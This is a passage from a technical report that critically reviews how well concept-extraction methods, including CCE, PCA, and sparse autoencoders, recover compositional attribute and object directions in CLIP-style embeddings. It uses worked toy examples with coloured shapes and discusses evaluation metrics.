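| "blue" (−1, −0.8) | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| "cube" (0.8, 1) | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| "sphere" (0.8, −1) | −0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

Every direction gives positive scores to the objects that have its concept and negative scores to the others, so every ROC-AUC is 1. But the sum of the "red" and "cube" directions is (1.8, 0.2), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the red cube and 0.62 with the red sphere. With the true directions, these cosines would be 1 and 0. A little variation between photographs would be enough to confuse the two objects.

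The tilted directions also allow false explanations. Adding 1.125 times "red" to 0.125 times "blue" gives (1, −1), the exact vector for the red sphere, although nothing in the picture is blue. Stein and colleagues illustrate this failure.

It affects the three measures differently. The cosine with the reference falls to 0.78 for every direction. The combination precision stays at 1, because the classifier can learn weights of 0.12 for "red" and 1.10 for "cube", and that weighted sum points exactly at the red cube. The reconstruction error stays at 0, because the weights are fitted separately for each picture. The red cube is again 0.12 times "red" plus 1.10 times "cube", while the blue cube is 5 times "blue" plus 5 times "cube".

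A three-by-three grid is a stricter test because the centred colours and shapes span four dimensions, so two scores can't compensate for every tilt. Even on this grid, high precision or low error doesn't guarantee that the individual directions are right.

### Results on CLEVR and the bird photographs

The last row of the table is Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), the method Stein and colleagues propose. Higher cosines, higher precisions and lower errors are better.

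| Directions | Cosine, CLEVR | Cosine, CUB | Precision, CLEVR | Precision, CUB | Error, CLEVR | Error, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 3.162 | 0.462 |
| PCA | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 3.684 | 0.472 |
| k-means | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 3.474 | 0.496 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 3.367 | 0.498 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.629 | 3.716 | 0.495 |
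| Random | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 4.925 | 0.545 |
| CCE | 0.992 | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 3.163 | 0.459 |

Random directions reach a precision of 0.568 on CLEVR, whereas ranking the pictures in random order would give about 0.11 if the nine combinations are equally common. Dictionary learning reaches 0.891, about three quarters of the way from the random directions' score to a perfect score of 1.

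Random directions explain almost none of an embedding, so their error is close to the average embedding length. The reference directions reduce this error by 36% on CLEVR and by only 15% on CUB. A sum of the two labelled attributes therefore leaves most of each embedding unexplained. The rest could come from the object's position, the lighting, the bird's species or a conjunctive part. The error doesn't distinguish between these because Stein and colleagues compute it on single pictures, without first averaging the pictures of each combination.

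#### Why PCA does well on one measure and badly on another

On CLEVR, PCA has the lowest cosine with the reference directions of the four standard methods, but the highest combination precision. The angles between the reference directions explain the low cosine. Stein and colleagues found cosines of about −0.5 between any two colours and between −0.15 and 0.19 for a colour and a shape. Three colour directions with pairwise cosines of −0.5 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. PCA's directions are perpendicular to each other, and a plane can contain only two such directions, so PCA can't return all three colours.

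The precision can stay high because the classifier learns its own weights, as in the square. PCA can find the part of the space that holds colour and shape without finding the directions that people would name. This hardly matters for predicting combinations, but it would be inaccurate to call one of these directions "red" in an explanation.

#### Methods that return combinations

Judging by their ROC-AUC values on CLEVR, the other three methods seem to have a different problem. The averages below come from the values Stein and colleagues list for each concept.

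| Directions | Three colours | Three shapes | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| k-means | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The paper prints two columns for k-means, and the table above uses the first. The averages in the second are 0.73, 0.77 and 0.96. In both columns, k-means detects "red cube" much better than it detects "red".

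Stein and colleagues cite semi-NMF's average of 0.907 over the six primitive concepts as evidence that directions can separate concepts well and still not compose. But that average combines shapes, which semi-NMF separates almost perfectly, with colours, which it separates rather poorly.

We would expect this split if the directions stood for whole combinations. Suppose a method returns a direction for "red cube", and shape affects the embedding more strongly than colour. The red cube then scores highest, followed by the other cubes, the other red objects, and everything else. The direction separates cubes from other shapes perfectly. When it is used to detect red, it ranks the red cube above all six kinds of non-red object, but ranks the red sphere and the red cylinder above only the four that are not cubes. The ROC-AUC for "red" is (6 + 4 + 4) / 18 = 0.78, close to the reported values for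 k-means and dictionary learning.

The cosines are also consistent with this interpretation. A vector halfway between perpendicular directions for "red" and "cube" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the average cosines for the three methods are 0.73 to 0.75.

Their objectives can favour combinations. K-means assigns each picture to a single cluster, so with nine clusters allowed, the natural split is one for each coloured shape. Dictionary learning can favour one direction for "red cube" over separate directions for "red" and "cube", just as SpLiCE can favour "red apple". The reference directions show that colour and shape are separable in these embeddings, so the found directions don't establish that CLIP stores "red cube" as a single item.

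CCE has the lowest average for combinations, but this isn't a weakness. A perfect direction for "red" doesn't separate the red cube from the other two red shapes, so its ROC-AUC for "red cube" is only 7/8, or about 0.88. A method that returns only primitive concepts should score about the same on combinations.

### Compositional Concept Extraction

CCE looks for one whole attribute at a time by searching for a small subspace of the embedding space in which the pictures fall into clear groups. These groups are meant to match the attribute's values, such as the three colours. The user chooses the number of attributes M, the number of values per attribute K and the number of dimensions per attribute S.

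1. Choose a random subspace with S dimensions and project all the embeddings onto it.
2. Group the projected embeddings into K clusters by direction, ignoring their lengths. The centres of the clusters are the provisional concepts.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace slightly, so that each picture moves closer to its own cluster and further from the others. The Silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are, guides the adjustment.
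4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result is stable, then save the K centres.
5. Remove the subspace from every embedding by subtracting the embedding's projection onto it.
6. Start again with what is left, until there are M groups of concepts.

Step 5 makes directions from different groups perpendicular but allows any angle between directions within a group. This combination distinguishes CCE from PCA and clustering. DebugML explains that PCA restricts the angles too much, because it makes even the colours perpendicular to one another, and that clustering doesn't restrict them at all.

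In step 3, CCE also rewards subspaces in which each cluster centre, mapped back to the full space, points in the same direction as the average of the cluster's original embeddings. This term is included because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and with about a thousand pictures it is easy to find a projection in which arbitrary groups look well separated. On CLEVR, the cosine with the reference fell from 0.99 to 0.78 without this term, and to 0.89 when another clustering objective replaced the Silhouette score.

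#### What the method assumes

The user has to choose the number of groups, M, and the number of concepts in each group, K. For CLEVR, Stein and colleagues set both to 3, so K matched the number of colours and the number of shapes, and the third group could capture unlabelled variation. On the bird subset they used four groups of five, which gives 20 candidates for six labelled concepts. For a small text dataset they used three groups, of sizes four, two and three. Someone who doesn't know the attributes in advance can't choose these numbers as well, and the CLEVR experiments don't measure how much worse the results are when the numbers are wrong.

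CCE also assumes that attributes occupy perpendicular subspaces, which is approximately true of the reference directions on CLEVR. But because the method enforces this, perpendicular groups in its output are not evidence about the model. The search order can also cause errors. If the first subspace contains most of "colour" and a little of "shape", step 5 removes both, and the later search for shapes uses embeddings that are missing some shape information.

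CCE works best when the values of an attribute are about equally common. Stein and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the red pictures from CLEVR, and the direction CCE found for "red" moved further from the reference as they removed more. Most attributes are rare in ordinary photographs, so this limit matters more there than on CLEVR. CCE is also slow, taking 191 seconds on CLEVR compared with 0.1 seconds for PCA.

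### How well the evidence supports the claims

On CLEVR, CCE almost exactly recovers the reference directions. Its cosine of 0.992 leaves little chance of tilted directions like those in the square, and the comparison with random directions rules out luck. The result is more convincing because CCE did similarly well with two other vision models. It again reached a precision of 1.00 and a cosine of 1.00 with a vision transformer, and 0.92 and 0.96 with a ResNet-50. However, the dataset suits the method perfectly, because it has clean images, balanced attributes and the same number of values as the user specified.

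The result is much weaker on CUB, which contains real pictures of birds. CCE has the best cosine and reconstruction error, but its combination precision of 0.648 is lower than PCA's 0.663 and about the same as that of k-means and dictionary learning. All four are far below the 0.808 of the reference directions. Stein and colleagues conclude that CCE finds more compositional concepts than the alternatives, but on CUB only the reconstruction error supports this.

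That error is weak evidence for the conclusion. CCE's error of 0.459 is slightly better than the reference's 0.462, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.004). A found direction can also score better than the reference without being more accurate, because the reference is computed by averaging, which minimises squared distance with equal weights, while this error uses unsquared distance and separate weights.

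#### Inconsistent numbers

The reference directions have a precision of up to 0.971 on CLEVR in the paper's text, but 1.000 in its table. PCA's precision of 0.981 is higher than the first value and 0.019 below the second, so neither value fits the paper's statement that all the standard methods have significantly lower compositionality than the reference. The statement does hold for k-means, dictionary learning and semi-NMF on CLEVR.

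CCE's reconstruction error on CLEVR is 3.163 in the main results and 3.41, with a standard deviation of 0.18, in the experiments that change parts of the method. Dictionary learning's error is 3.367, so CCE is better by the first figure and worse by the second. The cosine is 0.99 in both places.

The ROC-AUC values for birds are harder to accept. Semi-NMF scores between 0.07 and 0.17 on every concept, which is strange because each score is for the best of several directions. Random directions average 0.85, above CCE's 0.75. Selecting the best of many random directions could produce fairly high values, but the semi-NMF scores look like an error, perhaps a reversed sign, so it is safer to draw no conclusions from that table.

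#### The theorems

Stein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look for perpendicular attributes. They prove that if the vector of each combination is drawn independently from a spherical normal distribution, the averages for different attributes are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. But this assumption describes a model in which combinations share no parts, the same case that gives the chance value of R², so perpendicular averages are not evidence of composition here.

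A corollary states that the vector for each combination is approximately the sum of the vectors for its parts. The proof shows that the vector for "red cube" is correlated with "red" and "cube" and uncorrelated with "blue". This doesn't establish the sum, because a vector can be correlated with two directions and still have much of its length outside the plane they span.

Another theorem states that perpendicular directions compose if each separates its own concept perfectly. Its proof compares a red cube with pictures that are neither red nor cubes, but does not cover the red sphere. Suppose a red cube has a cosine of 0.1 with "red" and 0.1 with "cube", and a red sphere has 0.9 and −0.1. If all blue objects are below zero on "red", both directions can separate perfectly. Yet the two cosines sum to 0.2 for the red cube and 0.8 for the red sphere, so "red" plus "cube" scores the sphere higher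 than the cube.

These gaps don't affect the measured cosines, but they leave the idea that CLIP stores attributes as perpendicular directions a reasonable guess. CCE's success on CLEVR supports it better than the proofs do.

#### Concepts that nobody labelled

A comparison with labels can't credit a method for finding a real concept that the labels leave out. On the full CUB dataset, one of CCE's directions responded most strongly to birds held in someone's hand, which is not an annotated attribute. Adding it to a direction for white birds retrieved images of white birds in hands.

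Stein and colleagues chose such names by looking at the pictures with the highest scores, and GPT-4o's descriptions of the same directions show how uncertain the names are. GPT-4o produced "seagulls" for "white birds", "birds with food in their beaks" for "eating birds", and "wrens" for "brown birds". If the first direction represents seagulls, it represents a kind of object, and adding it to "eating" provides little evidence about whether CLIP represents "white" separately. Deciding which name is right would require pictures of other white birds, and identifying those again requires labels.

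Species recognition on the full dataset was also slightly better with CCE's directions (76.5%) than with those from semi-NMF (75.8%) or PCA (72.7%). Because random directions also support recognition well, a difference of this size is little evidence of whether the concepts are correct.

### Later work

In *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) adopt Stein and colleagues' definition of compositionality. They note that CCE needs many pictures that share a concept, whereas their own method extracts an object and its attributes from a single picture. Their method works with text-to-image generators, so it extends the idea but does not test it further on models that recognise images.

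*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) addresses PCA's arbitrary choice of axes. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, to find the main directions of variation in CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet validation images. It then applies Varimax, a rotation that makes each direction score high on a few images and near zero on the rest. The paper compares the rotated and unrotated directions visually, showing the nine highest-scoring images for two concepts, one hand-picked and one drawn at random from 50. The rotated directions look more coherent.

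The rotation may mix attributes with objects even when the images are coherent. In the square of red and blue cubes and spheres, every picture scores 1 or −1 on the colour axis. On the diagonal from the blue sphere to the red cube, those two pictures score −1.41 and 1.41, and the other two score zero. Varimax selects the diagonal because its scores are more uneven, so it returns a mixture of colour and shape. Selecting for uneven scores helps when a concept is present in only a few images, such as a particular animal in ImageNet. Whether Varimax finds primitive or composite concepts depends on how common they are in the dataset.

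*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses a more careful matching rule. It compares labelled concepts with k-means centres, linear classifiers trained to predict cluster membership, and sparse autoencoders. For each labelled concept, it picks the candidate with the highest F1 score on validation data. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the detector finds, so unlike the ROC-AUC, it also depends on whether a usable threshold exists. Separate validation data matter because k-means alone supplies up to 1,000 candidates, and some will match any label by chance. The rule still measures only detection. In the square, every tilted direction would get a perfect F1 score, so a study of attributes and objects would have to add the cosine with the reference or a test on combinations.

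## What sparse autoencoders recover

Ordinary dictionary learning on CLEVR returned directions that looked more like whole combinations than separate colours and shapes. Sparse autoencoders solve nearly the same problem. They are trained to rebuild each embedding from a few weakly active units, and a single unit for "red cube" does this better than one unit for "red" and another for "cube".

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

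Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, write a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder as

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Here x is an embedding from the model under study, b is a learned offset, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the activation of one unit, and each row of W_dec is that unit's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the offset plus a sum of directions, weighted by their activations. In the simplest version, training minimises

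loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of each activation, so most activations end up at zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations for each embedding instead of using an L1 penalty. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of units has to reconstruct the embedding without the others.

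### Why sparsity can favour whole combinations

Suppose "red" and "cube" are perpendicular vectors of length one, and the embedding of a red cube, after subtracting b, is their sum. Two primitive units reconstruct it with activations of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single "red cube" unit, pointing along (red + cube)/√2, reconstructs it with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the combination unit has the lower loss even though the embedding is additive. The gap grows with the number of parts: for a small red metal cube, represented as the sum of four perpendicular vectors of length one, the penalty is 4 with primitive units and 2 with a single unit.

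In practice, training shrinks all the activations slightly to reduce the penalty. The combination unit still gives a lower loss whenever the penalty is weak enough to keep the primitive units active (λ below 2 in this example).

Dictionary size matters once there are several combinations to rebuild. In an example with three colours and three shapes, the colour vectors have length one and are 120 degrees apart, roughly like the centred colours in CLEVR. The shape vectors have the same arrangement in a perpendicular plane. Each dictionary in the table, calculated for this report, rebuilds all nine combinations exactly. The last two columns are averages over the nine.

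| Units | Contents of the dictionary | Active units | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | three colours, three shapes | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | the same six and "red cube" | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 8 | blue, green, three shapes, three red combinations | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 9 | nine combinations | 1 | 1.41 |

Each spare unit lowers the sparsity penalty by representing a combination. With only six units, the penalty is lower if they represent the individual colours and shapes. Suppose instead that all six represent combinations, and that the three combinations without a unit share no colour or shape. If the red cube is one of those three, the autoencoder can still rebuild it by adding the red sphere, the red cylinder, the blue cube and the green cube, because the surplus colours and shapes cancel. Those four activations sum to 5.66. The penalty averaged over all nine combinations is then 2.83, compared with 2 for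 the six colour and shape units.

Dictionaries used in practice are often large enough to have units for attribute-object combinations. For an embedding of 512 numbers, a dictionary four times as wide has 2,048 units, more than the 1,962 pairs in the MIT-States benchmark. A dictionary 64 times as wide, the largest factor that Pach and colleagues tried, has 32,768 units, more than the 28,175 possible pairs of the benchmark's attributes and objects. Much of the dictionary has to represent other things, such as backgrounds, but common pairs could still get their own units.

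A TopK autoencoder also favours units that combine colour and shape, even without the L1 penalty. If one unit accounts for both, it frees one of the K places for a unit that reduces the error elsewhere. The Matryoshka design favours separate units for colour and shape, since its first group of units is a small dictionary, which works better when its units represent parts that many pictures share.

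### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow units replace a general one. For example, a dictionary might contain units for red fruit, red cars and red clothes instead of a unit for "red". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same outcome in terms of combinations. When colour and shape often occur together, an autoencoder can represent "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", an example the paper credits to Wattenberg and Viégas. In a grid of colours and shapes, a "red cube" unit fits both descriptions because it covers only part of "red" and merges "red" with "cube".

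In feature absorption, the dictionary keeps a general unit, but that unit doesn't respond to some examples of its concept. A "red" unit might respond to red cars and roses but not to strawberries, because the "strawberry" unit's direction already includes red. Similarly, in the seven-unit dictionary above, the "red" and "cube" units stay at zero for the red cube because the "red cube" unit replaces both.

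*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates the cause of absorption with four artificial features that have perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with four units. The autoencoder recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. Strawberries and redness are related in roughly this way, as are many attributes and objects in MIT-States.

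Absorption is easy to miss when comparing directions with a reference. The table shows three possible units in the three-by-three grid. The ROC-AUC measures how well each unit's activations separate red objects from the rest, counting ties as half.

| Unit | Pictures that activate it | Cosine with reference "red" | ROC-AUC for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | all red objects | 1 | 1 |
| "red" with absorption | red spheres and cylinders | 1 | 0.83 |
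| "red cube" | red cubes | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The absorbing dictionary still has a direction that points exactly at "red", so the gap can't be detected from that direction's cosine with the reference. Scoring pictures by their cosine with that direction, as Stein and colleagues did, would miss it too. The gap appears only in the activations, so evaluating a sparse autoencoder requires testing its encoder as well as its decoder.

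### Why two training runs can give different dictionaries

In the eight-unit dictionary, red has three combination units and no unit of its own. Replacing red with blue, green or any of the three shapes would give a dictionary that is exactly as good, so there are six of this kind. The "seed", which sets the random numbers used to start training, can determine which one appears. One run would then suggest that the model represents "blue" but not "red", and another would suggest the reverse, although the embeddings are identical.

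The general problem is that the embeddings alone do not determine the dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write an embedding as y = Az, where the columns of A are directions and z holds the activations. For any invertible matrix M,

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so AM is another dictionary that rebuilds the same embeddings. Requiring few active units rules out most of these alternatives, and with sufficiently sparse and varied data it can in theory single out the right dictionary. Training may still fail to find it. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, cite earlier work in which small changes in initialisation, sparsity or dictionary size produced very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error.

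Repeating the training with several seeds is therefore worthwhile, but agreement between runs doesn't show that the units are primitive. No dictionary of primitives does as well on the training objective as the nine-unit dictionary, so every run could learn the same nine combinations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar combinations of concepts, using synthetic data whose true concept directions they knew. For example, the training data might pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. The autoencoders failed on the new pairs. The team then kept the learned dictionary but replaced the encoder with an optimiser that solves for the activations separately for each input, as SpLiCE does. This didn't solve the problem. The same optimiser recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given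 the true dictionary, so the failure came mainly from the learned directions.

### Do single units look coherent?

Most studies of sparse autoencoders on vision-language models test whether each unit responds to one recognisable thing. Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on ImageNet embeddings from several layers of CLIP ViT-L/14. Their "monosemanticity score" measures how similar the pictures that activate a unit are to one another, with more weight on pictures that activate it strongly. They computed the similarities with a separate image model, DINOv2.

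At CLIP's final layer, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best unit of a TopK-type autoencoder scored 0.57 when the dictionary was as wide as the embedding, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide. In a Matryoshka autoencoder as wide as the embedding, about 90% of the units scored higher than the original neurons. Scores across the whole dictionary rose as it widened to four times the embedding's width, then fell as it widened further.

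The score also agrees with human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of pictures looked more focused on one thing, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal and 93.5% when they were furthest apart.

These results do not test composition, and the score may even favour combinations. Pictures of red cubes resemble one another more than pictures of red things in general do, so a "red cube" unit should score higher than a perfect "red" unit. Pach and colleagues' highest-scoring examples respond to close-ups of koalas and to hockey, which are whole objects or scenes. They also found that allowing fewer active units gave higher scores overall. With only one active unit per picture, that unit has to account for the whole picture, so a high score there does not show that the autoencoder has separated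 the picture into parts.

Pach and colleagues also attached an autoencoder to LLaVA-1.5's image encoder and changed the autoencoder's activations while the model generated text. Raising the activation of a "pencil" unit turned a love poem into a text about pencils, and lowering a "knife" unit removed knives from a description of a picture. The units therefore influence the model's output, which similarity scores alone can't establish. To test composition in a comparable way, one could raise a "red" unit for a picture of a blue cube and check whether the description changes to "red cube", then repeat this with a sphere.

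Some units appear to represent attributes. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows the pictures that most strongly activate selected units, including one for blondness in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Every CelebA picture shows a person, so it is unclear from these examples whether the unit represents "blond" or "blond person".

#### Units shared by images and text

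Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, looked for autoencoder units that represent the same concept in pictures and in words. They examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 units in an existing autoencoder trained on one layer of the generative model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each unit, a larger model described what the five pictures that activated it most strongly had in common, and did the same for the top five texts.

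The team classified 2,291 units as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal count depends heavily on how similar the two descriptions must be. Of the 249 units compared, 223 counted as multimodal at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at the chosen threshold of 0.8, and 23 at 0.9.

When CLIP matched the visual descriptions to the pictures they came from, it ranked the right description first in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for an earlier method. This test checks whether a description fits its pictures, but not whether the unit represents an attribute, an object or both. If a unit's top five pictures all show red cars, "red", "car" and "red car" all fit. "Multimodal" means only that image and text agree, so a unit for "red car" would also qualify.

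Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, instead changed how the autoencoder is trained. Their autoencoder takes image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It groups nearby patches that attend to one another, so each group approximates an object or part of one. Two extra penalties encourage each unit to cover a whole group and to specialise in particular groups.

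At layer 15, the average overlap between a unit's active patches and a coherent image region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. At layer 5, the share of units with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3%. The units became more coherent in space and across modalities, but neither measure compares them with labelled attributes and objects. Every patch of a red cube is red and part of a cube, so units for "red", "cube" and "red cube" could all have the same overlap with its region. The preference for units that specialise in particular regions might even discourage attribute units, because a general "red" unit should respond to every red object in an image.

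### Do units match labelled attributes?

Rocchi and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with directions learned from labels. An autoencoder's activations cannot be negative, so it can only produce sums of its dictionary directions with non-negative weights. These sums form a cone. If the directions are "red" and "cube", the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Concept bottlenecks also use non-negative activations and form cones, so the two methods can be compared by checking whether the autoencoder's cone contains the bottleneck's labelled directions.

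The team used ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, none of which is a vision-language model, on ImageNet and CUB. Coverage measures how much of the labelled directions lies in the autoencoder's cone. R² measures how well a linear function of the autoencoder's activations predicts the bottleneck's activations. Alignment averages the best correlations between individual units and labelled concepts, for both directions and activations. The table compares a trained TopK autoencoder with an untrained, random one on DINOv2.

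| Measure | CUB, trained | CUB, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| R² | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Alignment | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Coverage is higher for the random dictionary because random directions form a wide cone, so Rocchi and colleagues warn against using coverage alone. On CUB, R² is also high for random units, as expected given that random directions are useful in concept bottlenecks. The clearest evidence of learning is the difference between the trained and random dictionaries in R² and alignment on ImageNet.

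This comparison with labelled concepts does not test composition. In the three-by-three grid, the three red combinations add up to a vector exactly along "red", because the centred shapes cancel. A dictionary of the nine combinations therefore covers all six primitives perfectly, even though none of its units represents a primitive. It would also have a perfect R², since adding the activations of the three red units predicts "red". Counting the units needed for each labelled direction would distinguish this dictionary from one made of primitives, which needs only one unit per direction instead of three.

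#### Changing one attribute at a time

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test. They trained autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and built pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one labelled property, such as a bird whose belly is solid in one picture and striped in the other. If certain units represent "striped belly", they should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear.

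Klotz and colleagues find those units by comparing activations with labels, and they allow several units to represent one attribute. They start with the unit that best matches the label, then keep adding the unit that best accounts for the pictures the chosen units miss, until the match no longer improves. They count the attribute as present if any chosen unit is active. They also subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder to correct for the size of the dictionary.

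Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes in the picture pairs. Moderate sizes gave the best balance. Evidently, a unit in a large dictionary can correlate with an attribute in ordinary pictures but fail to respond when only that attribute changes.

This test is much stricter than a check for coherence, but a dictionary whose units represent combinations could still pass it. Suppose the units chosen for "red" are "red cube", "red sphere" and "red cylinder", which together detect every red object. If a red cube turns blue, the "red cube" unit switches off and "blue cube" switches on, as the test requires. Restricting the match to one unit would reveal the problem, because "red cube" alone finds only a third of the red objects and has an F1 score of 0.5. Klotz and colleagues report that groups of units consistently matched labels better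 than single units did. This would happen if the autoencoders had split attributes by object, but also if they had split them by shade, position or lighting.

### Building the primitives in

An unsupervised autoencoder may learn units that represent combinations. One remedy is to decide in advance what each unit represents. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) does this for the text embeddings that control the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers wrote roughly 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "on horseback", leaving out some combinations.

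Each concept has its own block of ten numbers. The block takes the same learned values whenever the prompt contains the concept, and is zero otherwise. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reproduce the prompt embeddings. There is no encoder or L1 penalty, because the labels already determine which blocks are active.

To test unseen combinations, the team replaced the block for "brune" (brown) hair with the one for "blond" and generated a picture from the result. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

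The separate blocks come from the labels. If y_k is the block for concept k and W_k the part of the decoder that reads it, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ W_k σ(y_k)

where the sum runs over the concepts in the prompt. Since y_k is the same in every prompt, W_k σ(y_k) is one fixed vector per concept, and the ten numbers give no more freedom than a single direction would. Training is therefore equivalent to fitting the best additive approximation by least squares. Such a fit returns a vector for every concept whether or not the embeddings are additive.

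Comparing the remainder with what shuffled labels give could show whether the prompt embeddings are additive. The generated images also provide some evidence, because the same vector change worked in many different prompts. But this evidence concerns a text encoder and an image generator. With about 1.3 million numbers per prompt, the embeddings appear to keep a separate vector for each token, so swapping "brune" for "blond" may do little more than overwrite one word. A similar result with CLIP's image embeddings would be more relevant, if some combinations were held out of the training set.

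### Tests on controlled combinations

The most direct test of whether a sparse autoencoder's units combine comes from language models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. It placed each phrase in the same short sentence and recorded which units were active at the noun. If the units represent parts, adding "yellow" should activate additional units while the units for "shovel" stay active.

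Instead, the noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its units, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. Absorption by a "yellow shovel" unit could explain this, but Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. Any added word also changes the noun's context, so comparing "yellow shovel" with a phrase like "another shovel" would show how much of the loss is specific to attributes.

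Bolik and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 70 known features. When two features appeared together, sufficiently wide autoencoders kept the units for both features. Spare units therefore allow combination units to form but don't guarantee it, and finding out which kind of unit a trained dictionary contains requires inspecting it.

A brief search for this report found no experiment that does so for a vision-language model on a complete grid of attributes and objects. Such an experiment would be straightforward with CLEVR. A researcher could train an autoencoder on a broad set of pictures, then record which of the nine coloured shapes activate each unit. A primitive "red" unit would respond to all three red shapes and nothing else. A combination unit would respond to only one coloured shape, and a "red" unit with absorption would respond to only some of the red shapes.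 Repeating this with several seeds and dictionary sizes would show how much the result depends on the autoencoder.

A harder test would leave one combination out of the training pictures. In the idealised grid, a dictionary of primitives reconstructs an unseen red cube with two active units and a total activation of 2. A dictionary of the other eight combinations needs four active units and a total activation of 5.66. If the encoder fails to activate those four, the reconstruction error rises instead.

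## Testing scenes with several objects

When a picture shows only a red cube, a model only needs to detect "red" and "cube" separately, because the colour can only belong to the cube. If there is a second object, the model also has to represent which colour goes with which shape. This is called binding, and most of the tests so far don't require it.

### Why separate parts are not enough

Suppose that a scene's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of its objects, and that each object's embedding is exactly additive. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere then has the embedding

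[u₀ + u(red) + u(cube)] + [u₀ + u(blue) + u(sphere)]

If a scene's embedding is the sum of vectors for its colors and shapes, a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere has the same embedding as one with a red cube and a blue sphere. No classifier can tell the two scenes apart from their embeddings.

The 2×2 worked example shows what could separate them. Its first coordinate represents colour, its second represents shape, and its third, of size e, is conjunctive. Adding the objects gives

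red cube + blue sphere = (1, 1, e) + (−1, −1, e) = (0, 0, 2e)

blue cube + red sphere = (−1, 1, −e) + (1, −1, −e) = (0, 0, −2e)

The swapped scenes differ only in the conjunctive coordinate, because their colours and shapes cancel. This coordinate also lowers the additive R². The table compares the distance between the swapped scenes with the distance produced by turning the blue sphere red.

| e | Additive R² | Distance between swapped scenes | Distance after recolouring one object |
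|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.83 |

With e = 0.25, the objects are almost perfectly additive, yet swapping the colours still moves the embedding about half as far as recolouring an object. A high R² on single objects therefore doesn't show that a model confuses scenes with swapped colours. Exact additivity would cause that confusion, but the theorem by Uselis and colleagues requires it for stable generalisation.

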